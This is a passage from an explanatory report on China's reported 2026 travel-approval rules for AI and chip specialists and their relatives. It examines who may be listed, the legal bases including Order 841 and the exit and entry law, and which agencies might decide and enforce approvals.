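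The size of her company would not protect her if officials valued its work. She also could not rely on the fact that someone else built the underlying models. Manus ran on Western models too, and the authorities still barred two of its co-founders from leaving China, though this was during an investigation of a particular sale.

The Chengdu founder may have received a warning without being on the list. Beijing warned the founders of AI firms against talent transfer in March 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. It adds that MicoMind, another Chinese AI startup, distanced itself from American businesses after such warnings. These warnings concern what founders do with their companies and teams, and don't mean that they need permission for a week's holiday in Thailand. Officials would probably take more interest in the Chengdu founder if she began talks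 to sell her company to an American buyer, but no source says that such talks put a founder on the list.

A model-training engineer at Alibaba who manages nobody would meet the reported criterion, but a system based on rank would miss him. He works on advanced AI at a company that Bloomberg named, and he may know which training methods failed, something a competitor can't learn by examining the finished model. That makes him a stronger candidate for the lists than many of his managers.

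Working at Alibaba does not by itself put an engineer on a list. The company has many engineers, and the reports don't describe how officials would tell the critical ones from the merely good ones. An engineer who runs the experiments that determine how the next model is trained can look the same from outside the company as one who keeps a small part of the software working. If officials have not told an engineer that he needs approval to travel, nothing in the reporting suggests that his job at Alibaba automatically requires it, though he may still have to report his trips.

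Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek only as examples, and the list may well include people from other firms. An engineer doing the same job at a company Bloomberg did not name would be in much the same position.

**A finance vice-president at Alibaba** far outranks the engineer at the same company, but she is a weaker candidate under the AI requirement's reported criterion because she does no advanced AI work. At a state-owned company, her seniority alone could be enough for her employer to hold her passport.

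She might still fall within it, however. Bloomberg reported that executives were among those notified and did not say that all of them had technical jobs. If she negotiates the purchase of AI chips or decides how much computing power each research team gets, she knows things about the company's AI plans that few engineers know. Officials might count that as involvement in advanced AI work. If she handles accounts for the shopping business, it is hard to see how they could list her, unless the looser reading of "also" is right and some posts are enough for a listing by themselves.

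The reports concern people at private firms in China who want to travel abroad. None of them mentions Chinese citizens who already live and work in another country, such as an engineer employed in Singapore. Even if the approval requirement applied to him, it would have little effect while he stayed in Singapore or flew from there to Tokyo. It could matter when he visited his parents in China and wanted to leave again.

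His employer might make a difference. If he works at the Singapore office of a Chinese AI company, the authorities could notify him through its headquarters. If he works for an American company and has never had an AI job in China, they may know little about his work. If they listed him before he moved, he would have needed approval to move, and it is unclear whether that approval would cover later visits home.

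Living in Singapore would not protect the engineer from an exit ban. Two of Manus's co-founders lived there when officials called them to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving. Under Order 841, the September exit and entry rules, the authorities can also bar citizens from leaving for six months to three years after they return if they have broken the law abroad in ways that endanger national security, according to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง* (2026), a Thai account, cites a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the new rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens at foreign private companies. It also says it is unclear how officials will enforce the rules. These powers to impose exit bans do not show that the engineer is on the AI list or needs approval for each trip.

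Bloomberg's May story mentions "AI professionals" and "individuals" without specifying their citizenship, which leaves it unclear whether the rule covers foreign nationals. A Canadian researcher who trains models at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou could know as much as any Chinese colleague, so the concern about leaks would apply equally to her.

Even so, the reports give little reason to think that she is on the list. InternetUA's account of the September follow-up describes the restrictions as applying to Chinese citizens. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, describes the Order 841 curbs the same way. No report mentions a foreign employee receiving a notice. She could still be restricted indirectly if her husband were an executive whose family needed approval. According to the available accounts, Bloomberg's September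 report mentions spouses but does not specify whether foreign ones are included.

### How many people might be on the list

No official count of listed people is known, and The Next Web's figure of "several thousand researchers" does not come from Bloomberg's May report.

DeepSeek had about 130 employees in total in early 2025, according to The Decoder, though it may have grown by May 2026. If officials had listed a tenth of those employees, that would have added 13 names, and listing all of them would have added only about 130. To reach 2,000 names, officials would have had to list the entire staff of about 15 companies of that size or many people at bigger firms.

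Alibaba could supply far more names, but its total headcount is a poor guide to how many people might qualify, because most of its employees do not build AI models.

"Critical importance to the country" would normally describe a small group, which suggests a list of dozens or hundreds of people rather than many thousands, but officials could interpret the phrase broadly. Bloomberg said in May that the authorities were "adding" people, so the lists may not be finished, and any number from that month would already be out of date.

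### Relatives and chip executives

The best evidence that the restrictions now cover more people is Bloomberg's report of 28 September 2026. In the passage that InternetUA quotes, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies must now get permission from Beijing before going abroad, even briefly. The authorities consider these executives' work critical to national security.

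Government departments reportedly notified the specialists themselves, but no account says that officials also contacted their spouses or children. An executive might therefore have to tell a spouse or adult child that a family holiday in Japan needs official permission. It is unclear who submits the request or who would be responsible if a relative left without approval.

Several Asian news outlets summarised the September report, and their versions differ on whose relatives need approval. The South Korean article *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) refers first to key AI and chip staff and then more specifically to executives. *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (Herald Business, 2026) goes further and describes an extension to the immediate families of the people who already needed approval. *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (星島日報, 2026), from Hong Kong's Sing Tao Daily, refers to the families of "some"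 top AI talent in one passage but omits "some" in another.

| Account of the September report | Whose relatives need approval |
| --- | --- |
| InternetUA | Certain executives at AI and chip companies |
| 黃 | Some senior figures in the AI and chip industries |
| 정 | Some key AI and chip staff, in particular executives |
| 星島日報 | Some top AI talent, or founders and company heads generally |
| Herald Business | Everyone who already needed approval |

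The narrower versions are more reliable. InternetUA quotes Bloomberg at length, and 黃 reports Bloomberg as saying it is unclear whether the same rule applies to the families of all restricted technology specialists. If that is what Bloomberg said, its report gave Herald Business no basis for extending the requirement to all of those families.

So a researcher may be on the list without their family needing approval too. The Alibaba engineer from the earlier example might be listed while his wife remains free to travel. Bloomberg's sources connected the family requirement with executives whose work officials regard as critical to national security. Those executives may be a smaller group than the people on the list, or just the first group that officials have told about the requirement.

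Relatives, by contrast, are chosen because of a family member's work. A violinist married to a chip executive needs approval even if she knows nothing about semiconductors. Her own importance to the country and her access to sensitive information do not seem to matter. If she also teaches at a state school, she may need her employer's consent too, so two separate authorities could each block the trip.

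The accounts mention spouses and children, but don't make clear whether parents, siblings, unmarried partners or adult children who live on their own need approval. It is also unclear whether a child who studies abroad and comes home for the summer needs approval to return to university, since the reports describe short trips. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, lists tourism, family visits and short business trips as purposes that need approval, and does not mention study.

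A senior figure at a well-known Chinese maker of AI chips described a different arrangement to 星島日報. He said the company's secret-bearing personnel, including himself, had been under travel restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even for a trip to Hong Kong. But his wife and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual.

His account comes from one anonymous person at one company, but it is the only one in the September coverage that clearly comes from someone other than Bloomberg's sources. It supports the view that the family requirement does not apply to every restricted executive, at least not yet. It is weaker evidence about the AI list, because he described himself as secret-bearing, a category that already required approval under the secrecy law, and officials may never have put him on the newer list.

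The same account suggests that part of what looks like a September extension of the restrictions to chip executives could be an older practice that reporters had not covered in May. Bloomberg's May story concerned people in AI and did not mention chipmakers. The September report did, and according to Herald Business, its sources attributed the travel limits on AI and chip executives to the importance of their work to national security. Some chip executives presumably need approval themselves, since it would be odd to require an executive's children to get it but not the executive, and at least one says he has needed it for years.

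吳 notes that China's older travel limits have sometimes affected families too. The September change appears to extend this practice to private companies.

The reported purpose is to keep important technical knowledge and sensitive information from reaching other countries. 吳 attributes this explanation to officials, but no official statement about the family requirement is known, and the wording closely follows what Bloomberg's sources said. 吳 also reports outside speculation that the authorities would present the rule as protection for families while really trying to stop whole households from leaving together. There is no direct evidence for this motive, but it would explain why officials care about relatives who know nothing about AI, since an executive who travels alone has a strong reason to come back.

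More people will probably need approval. Bloomberg's sources said in September that Beijing planned to expand the list over time, according to InternetUA. They did not say how quickly, or whether the new names would be mainly AI specialists, people in the chip industry or more relatives of people already listed.

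## What law could the approval requirement rest on?

No report names a law behind the approval requirement. Bloomberg attributed it only to "relevant authorities", and MLex named an agency but no statute. The published laws can still be compared with press accounts, in which officials choose people for their importance to the country and expect them to get permission before each trip.

None of the likely laws fully matches the approval requirement. The exit and entry law lets central government departments stop citizens from leaving on security grounds, even if they have broken no rule, but it doesn't require anyone to seek approval first. The secrecy law requires approval only for people with access to state secrets. Order 841, the exit and entry rules in force since September, lets officials bar people from leaving if they have broken certain other rules, but it came too late to explain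 the notices people received in May.

### The security power in the exit and entry law

Article 12 of the *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since 1 July 2013, lists the citizens who may not leave the country. Song and Guan, the Han Kun lawyers, paraphrase Article 12(5) as barring a person from leaving if the competent departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, decide that the departure may endanger national security or interests.

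Article 12(5) doesn't require an offence or an investigation. "May endanger" is a low threshold, and "interests" covers more than security. An official could argue that China has an interest in keeping a leading researcher's knowledge at home, and nothing in the paraphrased wording rules that out. The earlier law on citizens' exit and entry, from 1985, set a higher threshold. Officials could refuse exit on this ground only if they believed the departure would harm national security or cause major loss to national interests. The secrecy law still uses much the same test.

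This provision comes closest, of those published, to covering the people on the AI list. It was in force long before May 2026 and could also have covered the Manus founders, though no report names the law the authorities used to stop them.

However, only a State Council department can make the decision, so a province or a city police force could not use Article 12(5) on its own. The article also lets a department forbid a departure but doesn't require anyone to ask for permission, so it doesn't stop an engineer from going abroad unless a department has already decided to forbid it.

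Officials could still use it to create something like an approval system. A ministry could decide that a researcher may not leave, lift the decision for a conference in Singapore, and impose it again afterwards. Or it could make no decision and only warn her that it would bar her from leaving if she booked a flight without asking. Nobody has reported either arrangement, but to the researcher both would feel much like the requirement Bloomberg described.

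China used to require approval for private trips under published rules. Under the 1985 law, residents applied to the local police, who had to approve the trip unless one of the listed grounds for refusal applied. The implementing rules gave the police 30 days to decide, or 60 in remote areas. Applicants who heard nothing could demand an answer, and those who thought a refusal broke the law could appeal to the next level of the police. No one has reported a deadline, a list of grounds for refusal or a route of appeal for AI staff.

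### What Order 841 added

Premier Li Qiang signed Order 841 on 22 July 2026, according to People's Daily, and it took effect on 15 September, almost four months after Bloomberg's report. The order therefore can't have been the legal basis for the original notices. At most it could have given officials a new basis for restrictions they were already applying.

Article 4 of the order sets out three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving. In a joint question-and-answer, the Justice Ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the NIA said the exit and entry law authorises these additions. The table compares them with Article 12(5).

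| Provision | What must be true of the person | Who decides | Length of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 12(5) of the law | Departure may endanger national security or interests | State Council departments | None specified |
| Order 841, document and border offences | Has served administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty |
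| Order 841, offences abroad | Has broken the law abroad and endangered national security and interests | State Council departments or the home province's government | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
| Order 841, technology offences | Has broken export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | None specified |

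The technology ground matters most for AI companies. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, written for the law firm DLA Piper, pointed out that a ban on this ground has no fixed time limit. An engineer barred on it therefore can't know when the ban must end, unlike someone barred for lying to get a passport.

A department may have to renew an open-ended ban regularly to keep it in the border-control system. A notice to Shandong courts, posted in 2019, says that an entry in the system normally lasts no more than three months at a time. The limit is six months for people with unfinished civil cases or unpaid taxes, and a year for suspects in major national security crimes. The notice sets no limit on the number of renewals, and the time limits may no longer apply.

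The Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration define a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes handing over technical secrets and providing technical services, so no goods have to cross the border. A consulting contract with a foreign AI company could be a technology export, but a holiday in Thailand is not.

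Rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, deal with travel more directly. Article 13 forbids three ways of transferring technology that China bans from export: sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, and arranging training across borders. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), who quote the article in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示*, another Han Kun commentary, read the technology ground in Order 841 as a way to enforce this at the border. If an AI company sent an engineer to Singapore to teach a new team a banned technique, the trip could be part of the breach.

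The list of rules is also open-ended. After export control and technology trade, the Chinese text adds *deng*, roughly "and so on", which could bring in rules on data or secrecy. It would be a long stretch to include an unpublished instruction to ask before travelling, because ignoring that instruction would then itself be the breach required for the order. Officials would also have to argue that this breach might endanger industrial or technological security.

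The joint statement describes people who leave China "in violation of rules" and then illegally transfer technology abroad, which suggests that officials do connect unauthorised travel with leaks. It doesn't specify which rules. They could be rules requiring certain staff to get approval before travelling, or the ordinary rules against crossing the border with false papers.

### An engineer who has broken no rule

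All three grounds in Article 4 depend on what a person has already done. Suppose a listed engineer at Alibaba wants to spend a week in Japan and has never sent restricted technology abroad, committed an offence in another country or served detention for a border offence. Article 4 doesn't apply to him, however valuable his knowledge.

Article 3 of the order does apply to him, as it does to every traveller. He must give a true and lawful reason for the trip, and immigration officers can question him and ask for documents or electronic data. They can refuse to let him leave if he claims to be sightseeing but has arranged a job interview with a Japanese AI company. But Article 3 gives them no grounds to stop a real sightseeing trip, however important he is to Chinese AI.

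Song and Guan similarly write that the technology ground applies only after a violation, and that officials can't bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Their English text says the order "does not introduce a completely new exit-approval regime". The Chinese version, *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), says more precisely that the order adds no *general* exit approval. That wording leaves room for other rules that require particular groups to get approval, such as the one for secret-bearing personnel.

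Even so, the two lawyers name AI research staff among the people who need particular attention. They advise companies to check before a trip what core technical staff will share, and to keep written records. A company that follows this advice could be reviewing its engineers' trips on its own initiative, and the engineers might find it hard to tell such a review from a government requirement.

CISTEC, the Japanese trade-control centre, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a basis for security exit bans even where nobody has broken export-control or similar rules. This is partly right, because the ground for offences abroad covers other kinds of illegal conduct, though it still requires some illegal conduct. In CISTEC's own translation, the technology ground also requires a breach of export-control or similar rules. If CISTEC means that a security risk is enough without any violation, its comment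 describes Article 12(5) better than Order 841.

Han Kun's reading of Order 841 is closer to the text, but it doesn't limit Article 12(5). Although the order doesn't cover the Alibaba engineer, a ministry could still keep him in China by deciding that his departure may endanger national interests. That decision would be based on what he knows as well as where he works.

Two other regulations, issued in April 2026, are closer in time to the May notices. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report republished by ChinaTechNews.com, cites the rights group Safeguard Defenders as saying both expanded the use of exit bans. The group says they aim to punish foreign companies that move business out of China, for example by leaving joint ventures or switching to suppliers elsewhere. That aim doesn't fit well with a requirement that applies to Chinese researchers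 at Chinese companies who haven't necessarily done anything wrong.

### Press accounts that leave out the breach

Several news reports made Order 841 seem to fit the AI list much better than it does. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) opened by saying that the rules bar citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security" from leaving, and the Globe and Mail's opening also referred to people deemed a risk. On that description, officials would only have to judge someone dangerous to stop them from leaving, which sounds a lot like putting strategically important people on a list.

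Both articles and the AFP report in The New Indian Express leave violations of export or technology rules out of their first sentences and mention them further down. Readers who stop after the opening would come away with the wrong test.

Other accounts correctly mentioned the violation from the start. MLex's *China links export-control violations to exit-ban risk* (2026) put it in the headline. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026), says that a citizen who violates technology trade rules could face a ban if the action endangers industrial or technological security. This is slightly too narrow, because under the order a violation that *may* endanger security is enough.

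Xinhua's official English summary, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), says only that the order "refines restrictive measures" and doesn't mention exit bans.

On 11 September, China's Justice Ministry rejected claims that the order would make it harder for ordinary people to go abroad. It said that citizens with proper reasons such as tourism, family visits, business or study could leave as usual if they met the legal conditions. A listed researcher going on a family holiday has one of those reasons. But the statement doesn't mention any approval requirement for AI staff, and it is unclear whether such a requirement would count as one of the "legal conditions".

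Human Rights Watch argues in *New Border Decree Curtails Right to Leave* (2026) that the order gives administrative authorities more room to arbitrarily bar people from leaving the country. The requirement of a breach limits that discretion only if someone outside the deciding ministry can check whether a breach took place.

### Written reasons and redress

Article 6 of Order 841 requires an authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons, legal basis and "avenues of redress", according to the translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The authority doesn't have to tell the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation "or similar matters".

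This exception could cover most cases involving AI staff. A ministry that bars a researcher from leaving because her departure may endanger national security can easily claim that explaining the decision would endanger it too. Song and Guan read Article 6 as requiring notice before the ban takes effect, but the article sets no deadline.

Feng Zhenghu, a Chinese rights activist, describes the likely result in an essay translated by Cowhig (2026), *Those Words "May Refrain from Informing"*. He thinks the people most at risk are those who return to China and discover only at the port that they can't leave again, without being told the full reasons. The Globe and Mail also reports that people often learn of exit bans only when they try to travel.

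The Shandong notice describes in more detail what happens at the border, though it predates Order 841 and is addressed to courts. A deciding authority that can't issue a written decision because of secrecy must give border officers a clear script for informing the traveller orally. The model script names the case, the law, the authority and a contact person. If the traveller objects, the deciding authority supplies the officers with background material and suggested wording, and may speak to the traveller directly if necessary. The traveller doesn't get an independent hearing at the airport.

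Article 6 doesn't name any way to challenge a ban, although Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, said that the order provides "clearer channels for seeking remedies", according to the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). Chinese administrative law generally offers two remedies, a review inside the government, known as administrative reconsideration, and a lawsuit against the authority. A central ministry normally reviews its own decisions. A lawsuit is hard to prepare without knowing the reasons for the ban, and Order 841 doesn't specify how a court should handle a case in which the ministry has kept them secret.

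A listed researcher waiting for permission is in an even weaker position. Article 6 protects people whom an authority has formally barred from leaving. If officials don't answer her request, there may be no formal ban, in which case she would have no written reasons and nothing obvious to challenge. In theory she could still board a plane if border officers had no formal ban to enforce, but she might then have to explain herself to the officials who had told her to ask permission.

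### Secrecy law or informal instruction?

The secrecy law is the best procedural match for the rule because it requires approval in advance. Border officers also have a way to stop the people it covers. The Shandong notice's table of reasons for border controls includes a code, 393, for secret-bearing personnel. The table has no code for people important to the country, though authorities can describe other reasons in words.

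Officials could try to bring AI researchers under this law by treating unreleased training methods as state secrets. The 2025 reports about DeepSeek raised that possibility. Hong Kong's Sing Tao Daily used the term "secret-bearing personnel" in its headline about the September restrictions on relatives. That may have been loose wording, since Bloomberg's sources reportedly gave a different reason for those restrictions.

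But the secrecy law covers people because of the posts they hold, not their individual importance. It would also be an odd law to apply to researchers who publish much of their work, as DeepSeek's do, although a company can release one model and keep its work on the next one secret. The law may well explain why some people on the list need approval, but probably not why all of them do.

An informal instruction would explain more of the approval requirement. Officials can give one to anyone, without publishing a definition of importance or finding that the person has broken a rule. Their 2025 advice on travel to the United States worked this way. An informal instruction would also explain why no text has surfaced, but so would an unpublished internal document, which MLex's wording suggests.

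Even an informal requirement could be effective, because a founder who depends on officials' goodwill has good reason to comply, and a State Council department could use Article 12(5) against one who didn't. The most likely arrangement is therefore an unpublished instruction to selected people, backed by the formal power to stop them from leaving. This is an inference from the published law and the press reports, and no source has confirmed it.

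Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, told reporters in September that Order 841 would "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, according to Reuters. His council deals with Beijing on behalf of a rival government, so he is not neutral. His claim could be true of some exit bans, but not of the approval requirement, because the order contains no procedure for AI researchers to apply for permission to travel.

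The reported extension to relatives is even harder to reconcile with published law. For example, an executive's husband who teaches piano has no secret-bearing post and has broken no technology rule. To stop him from leaving, a ministry would have to argue under Article 12(5) that his trip abroad may endanger national interests, whereas an official can tell the couple to ask before travelling without making that argument.

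## Which agencies decide, and how does a listed person get approval?

Nobody has publicly identified the agency that decides whether a listed person may travel. Officers of the National Immigration Administration (NIA) would stop anyone who tried to cross the border without permission, and MLex reported that the NIA issued the measures. It is still unclear who chose the people on the list and who answers their requests. No published account describes how to apply.

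### Four tasks, perhaps several agencies

Under China's published travel controls, different institutions usually share the work of proposing names, deciding who goes on the list, answering travel requests, and stopping people who try to leave without permission. Universities, for example, choose which professors to register and approve or refuse their trips, while the police issue the passports.

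An account that names one agency may therefore be right about one task but not cover the others. For example, a district official in Hangzhou might suggest a researcher's name, a ministry in Beijing might approve it, and a police officer might phone to tell her. She could then identify the police, but probably not the offices that chose her. If Bloomberg's sources include listed people, they may not know who chose them either, which would explain why the May story refers only to "government agencies" and "relevant authorities". The reporters may also have known more than they printed, since naming a small office could expose a source.

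According to InternetUA's extracts from the September follow-up, relatives of certain executives need permission "from Beijing". The phrase may mean that the central government decides, but it could also cover a provincial office, because journalists often use a capital's name for a country's government as a whole. Bloomberg did so in May when it wrote of "Beijing's demand" that Meta unwind the Manus purchase.

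Bloomberg's fax to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology doesn't show who decides either, because reporters routinely ask the ministry that oversees an industry about news affecting it, whether or not the ministry was involved.

### The agency MLex named

MLex attributed the measures to the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security. This is most likely the National Immigration Administration (NIA), which uses both names. The NIA signed its *Announcement on the Implementation of Electronic Border Administration Area Permit* (2026), a notice about permits for visiting border areas, with one name in brackets after the other.

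The same notice also mentions the "exit and entry administrations" of local police forces, which take applications in person. A listed person who says "the exit-entry administration" could therefore mean the national body or a local office. MLex describes the agency as directly under the ministry, which fits the national body better.

The NIA's officers check everyone who leaves. Under Article 11 of the exit and entry law (English text in China Daily, 2021), citizens present their documents to border inspectors and may leave "upon examination and approval". Every citizen needs this approval, whether or not they work in AI, and inspectors give it at the port. Bloomberg described a different permission that people must get before they travel.

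Published rules give the NIA little power to choose whom to stop. Under Order 841, immigration authorities can turn back travellers who give false documents or statements, and can ban people who have served detention for document fraud or illegal border crossing. In security and technology cases, another body decides and must promptly notify the immigration authorities. According to Sinocism's translation, they then tell the traveller what the notice contains, so a border officer may not know any reasons beyond those in the notice.

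The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the NIA, has more power to act. Refworld's *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) makes it and the foreign ministry jointly responsible for exit and entry affairs and requires both to cooperate closely with other central departments. Article 12(5) lets "competent departments under the State Council" bar people from leaving on security grounds. The translation published by China Daily (2018) doesn't name a ministry, but the Ministry of Public Security would be an obvious candidate.

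Even so, immigration officials are poorly placed to judge which Alibaba engineers matter most to Chinese AI. If the NIA did issue the measures, it probably got the names from someone else. MLex's word "issued" would fit even if the NIA only instructed its own border posts and local offices after others had chosen the people.

### Who could judge a person's importance?

The closest known precedent for a government list of technical experts comes from rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce ministry had asked Chinese rare-earth companies for lists of their technical specialists. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information*, the companies had to include each person's field of expertise, education, research experience and personal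 information.

The ministry reportedly wanted an official list of experts so it could track them continuously and prevent them from leaking confidential information abroad. Some experts also had to hand their passports to their employer or local authorities. *MofCom’s making a REE expert list, and checking it twice* (2025), from the consultancy newsletter Trivium China, notes that the ministry oversees China's export controls, which helps explain why it was given the task.

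If officials used the same method for AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba would supply names and career details, and officials would choose from those names. This would help officials identify the most important engineers, because managers know who they are. However, no report describes such a request to an AI company. Officials could also find many leading researchers from their published papers.

The commerce ministry has other connections to AI staff. It is the only ministry named in Order 841 among the bodies that may bar people who break technology rules. It also conducted what Asia Times described as a national security review of the Manus sale. These powers concern technology transfers and people who have broken rules, so they don't show that the ministry keeps a list of people who have neither transferred technology nor broken rules.

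The evidence on the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), comes from its dealings with AI companies and their founders. It summoned the two Manus founders in March 2026, and they learned after the meeting that they couldn't leave China. But neither Bloomberg Government nor The Standard identifies which agency imposed the ban. The NDRC may have imposed it or asked another department to do so.

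When an AFP reporter asked about the bans on 26 March, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). The ministry may know nothing about cases it doesn't handle, so a similar answer about AI staff would reveal little about whether other agencies restrict them.

The NDRC also helped impose the clearance requirement for American capital that The Next Web reported in May. It is therefore plausible that the commission is involved in travel approvals, although it normally handles investment rather than personal travel.

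The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has more direct power over travel. Article 33 of the counter-espionage law allows it to bar people who endanger national security from leaving China, according to Wikiwand's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*. As revised in 2023, the power covers anyone under investigation whom the authorities consider a potential security risk once abroad, according to The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision to the anti-espionage law?*

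The two summaries differ on whether the power requires an investigation. If it doesn't, the ministry could bar a researcher from leaving merely because of what she might reveal abroad. Preventing such leaks is also close to the ministry's ordinary work. But no report connects the ministry with the AI list, and the law's power to bar people from leaving is not a procedure for approving their trips.

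Provincial governments are more likely to have proposed names or delivered notices. Local officials gave the 2025 travel advice to AI leaders and, The Asia Business Daily reports, to robotics executives. They know the companies in their area and may meet the founders regularly. Their published power to stop anyone from leaving is much narrower, because Order 841 gives provincial governments a say only over residents who have broken the law abroad and endangered national security. HRIC points out that embassies and consulates help establish what the person did.

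The remaining two bodies regulate the AI industry but have even weaker reported links to travel. The industry ministry has relevant expertise and might count as a competent department under Article 12(5), but its only connection to the story is Bloomberg's request for comment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was examining DeepSeek and the AI start-up Moonshot AI in September, but over suspected transfers of user queries involving the American AI model Claude, not over staff travel. InternetUA reports this, citing the technology site Gizmodo.

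In the week before Order 841 took effect, the regulator tried to reassure the public online that the new border rules targeted cross-border lawbreaking, not ordinary trips abroad, according to ABC News. The regulator monitors online discussion, so calming public worry about a new law is part of its job. Article 4 of the order doesn't list it among the bodies that can ban people from leaving.

| Task | Candidate | Evidence |
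| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing names | AI companies | Rare-earth companies had to list their experts in 2025; no report describes the same for AI |
| Proposing names | Provincial governments | Local officials advised AI leaders on travel in 2025 |
| Proposing names | Industry ministry | Oversees the sector; no reported role |
| Deciding the list | NDRC | Summoned the Manus founders before their exit bans; required clearance for American capital |
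| Deciding the list | Commerce ministry | Collected names of rare-earth experts; can bar people who break technology rules |
| Deciding the list | Ministry of State Security | Can bar people from leaving under the counter-espionage law; no reported role |
| Deciding the list | Cyberspace Administration | Regulates AI companies' handling of data; no reported role in travel |
| Ruling on each trip | NIA or local police | MLex reported that the NIA issued the measures, but not that it answers requests |
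| Ruling on each trip | The body that listed the person | An inference from Order 841, under which the same authority decides on a ban and gives the reasons |
| Enforcing the ruling | NIA border officers | Published law gives them this task |

Only the enforcement row is based on published law. The NDRC and the commerce ministry are the most likely to be responsible for the list, because both have already dealt with individual technology experts or founders in cases about technology leaving China. They may share the work with the police or state security. Bloomberg's plural "agencies" is equally consistent with that arrangement and with separate ministries that each restrict people in their own field.

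Bloomberg wrote of "the list", but there may be several if ministries act separately. A researcher could then get permission from one ministry and still need it from another. No source has described how the agencies coordinate.

### From the notice to the airport

Bloomberg reports that the authorities notify people on the list and that these people need approval before they travel abroad. It doesn't describe how they get that approval.

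**The notice** could be a letter, a phone call or a conversation at the office. Bloomberg reported only that the authorities had "informed" people and, according to 黃, that departments had recently been explaining the wider restrictions to those affected. A letter would show the researcher which agency had restricted her and perhaps whom to contact, but after a phone call she would have nothing to show a lawyer or the workshop's organisers.

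She then has to find out where to apply. She might apply through the official who notified her, the local police office that handles passports, or her company. Any of these would be normal in China, but no report identifies the right one for AI staff. A police clerk could accept her form but have to send it to another agency, since the clerk can't judge what she might reveal in Seoul.

For comparison, the NIA's notice about border-area permits explains who can apply online, who must come in person and how long a permit lasts, and gives a helpline number, 12367. No such notice for AI staff is known, so the researcher can't check for herself whether her request is complete.

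It is also unclear what information she must provide. People who went to the United States despite the 2025 advice against travel there had to report their plans and meetings. An official who already receives such reports would probably want the same details in a request for approval. For Seoul, this might mean the programme, the names of the people she plans to see and a draft of her talk. No one has reported which documents are required, or whether listed people must report back when they return.

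Bloomberg described how officials judge people, but not how they judge trips. The researcher's importance can't be the only consideration, because it doesn't change between trips, and officials would have to refuse a family holiday as well as a workshop. They presumably also weigh the destination, the purpose and the people she will meet, and perhaps whether her family is travelling with her.

The 2025 advice was for executives to avoid the United States and its allies "unless absolutely necessary", according to The Asia Business Daily's summary. By that rough test, a trip to Seoul would be harder to justify than one to a country that is not a US ally. It is unclear whether officials still use the test. Bloomberg's May report mentions overseas travel generally and does not list favoured or forbidden countries.

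It also leaves unclear whether Hong Kong and Macau count as overseas. Officials who wanted to prevent leaks would have a reason to include Hong Kong, which has many foreign companies and an international airport. If they did, a listed researcher in Shenzhen, just across the border, could need approval for a weekend trip there.

There is no known deadline for the authorities to decide on a request. If a listed person has a week to answer a workshop invitation and approval takes a month, she must either decline or accept and risk having to cancel, which could lose her the cost of the flight and leave a gap in the programme. A trip to see a sick parent abroad would leave even less time, and no report mentions an urgent procedure.

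Her employer could help by explaining why the trip is useful or promising to check her slides, or it could refuse to give her leave. The Next Web wrote that managers sometimes present handing over passports as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, with little practical difference. If her company keeps her passport, as DeepSeek's parent reportedly did with key staff, she needs the company to return it even after officials approve the trip.

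It is unclear whether border officers are told of the decision on a travel request. The authorities could enter a listed person's name in the border-control system and lift the restriction for each approved trip. This would be technically straightforward because the exit and entry law provides for a shared information platform. But if an official forgot to update the entry, the traveler could be stopped at the airport despite having valid permission. The traveler would then want written proof of approval, but no report describes any.

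Alternatively, the authorities might leave her name out of the system and rely on her to ask for approval. The best evidence of which approach they use would be a case where a listed person tried to leave without approval, but no such case is publicly known. If border officers let that person through, the requirement probably depends more on obedience than on border checks.

If officials refuse the trip, the researcher has no published appeal process specific to this rule. No report describes a written refusal or a second review. She could ask again for a shorter visit or offer to speak by video, but it is unknown whether officials negotiate over such details.

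Older research is of limited help in filling these gaps. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) found that scholarship on the country's exit rules was scarce and mostly concerned bans on citizens who already held valid passports. That scholarship can help explain how the state stops someone at the border, but it is less useful for finding out whom to ask for permission.

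### Has anyone been refused since May 2026?

No known press report since 26 May 2026 describes a particular listed person whose trip the authorities refused or allowed. The closest evidence is Bloomberg's statement in September that the measures were not a blanket ban. This may mean that some people have received approval and travelled, or only that approval is possible in principle. The available summaries give no examples.

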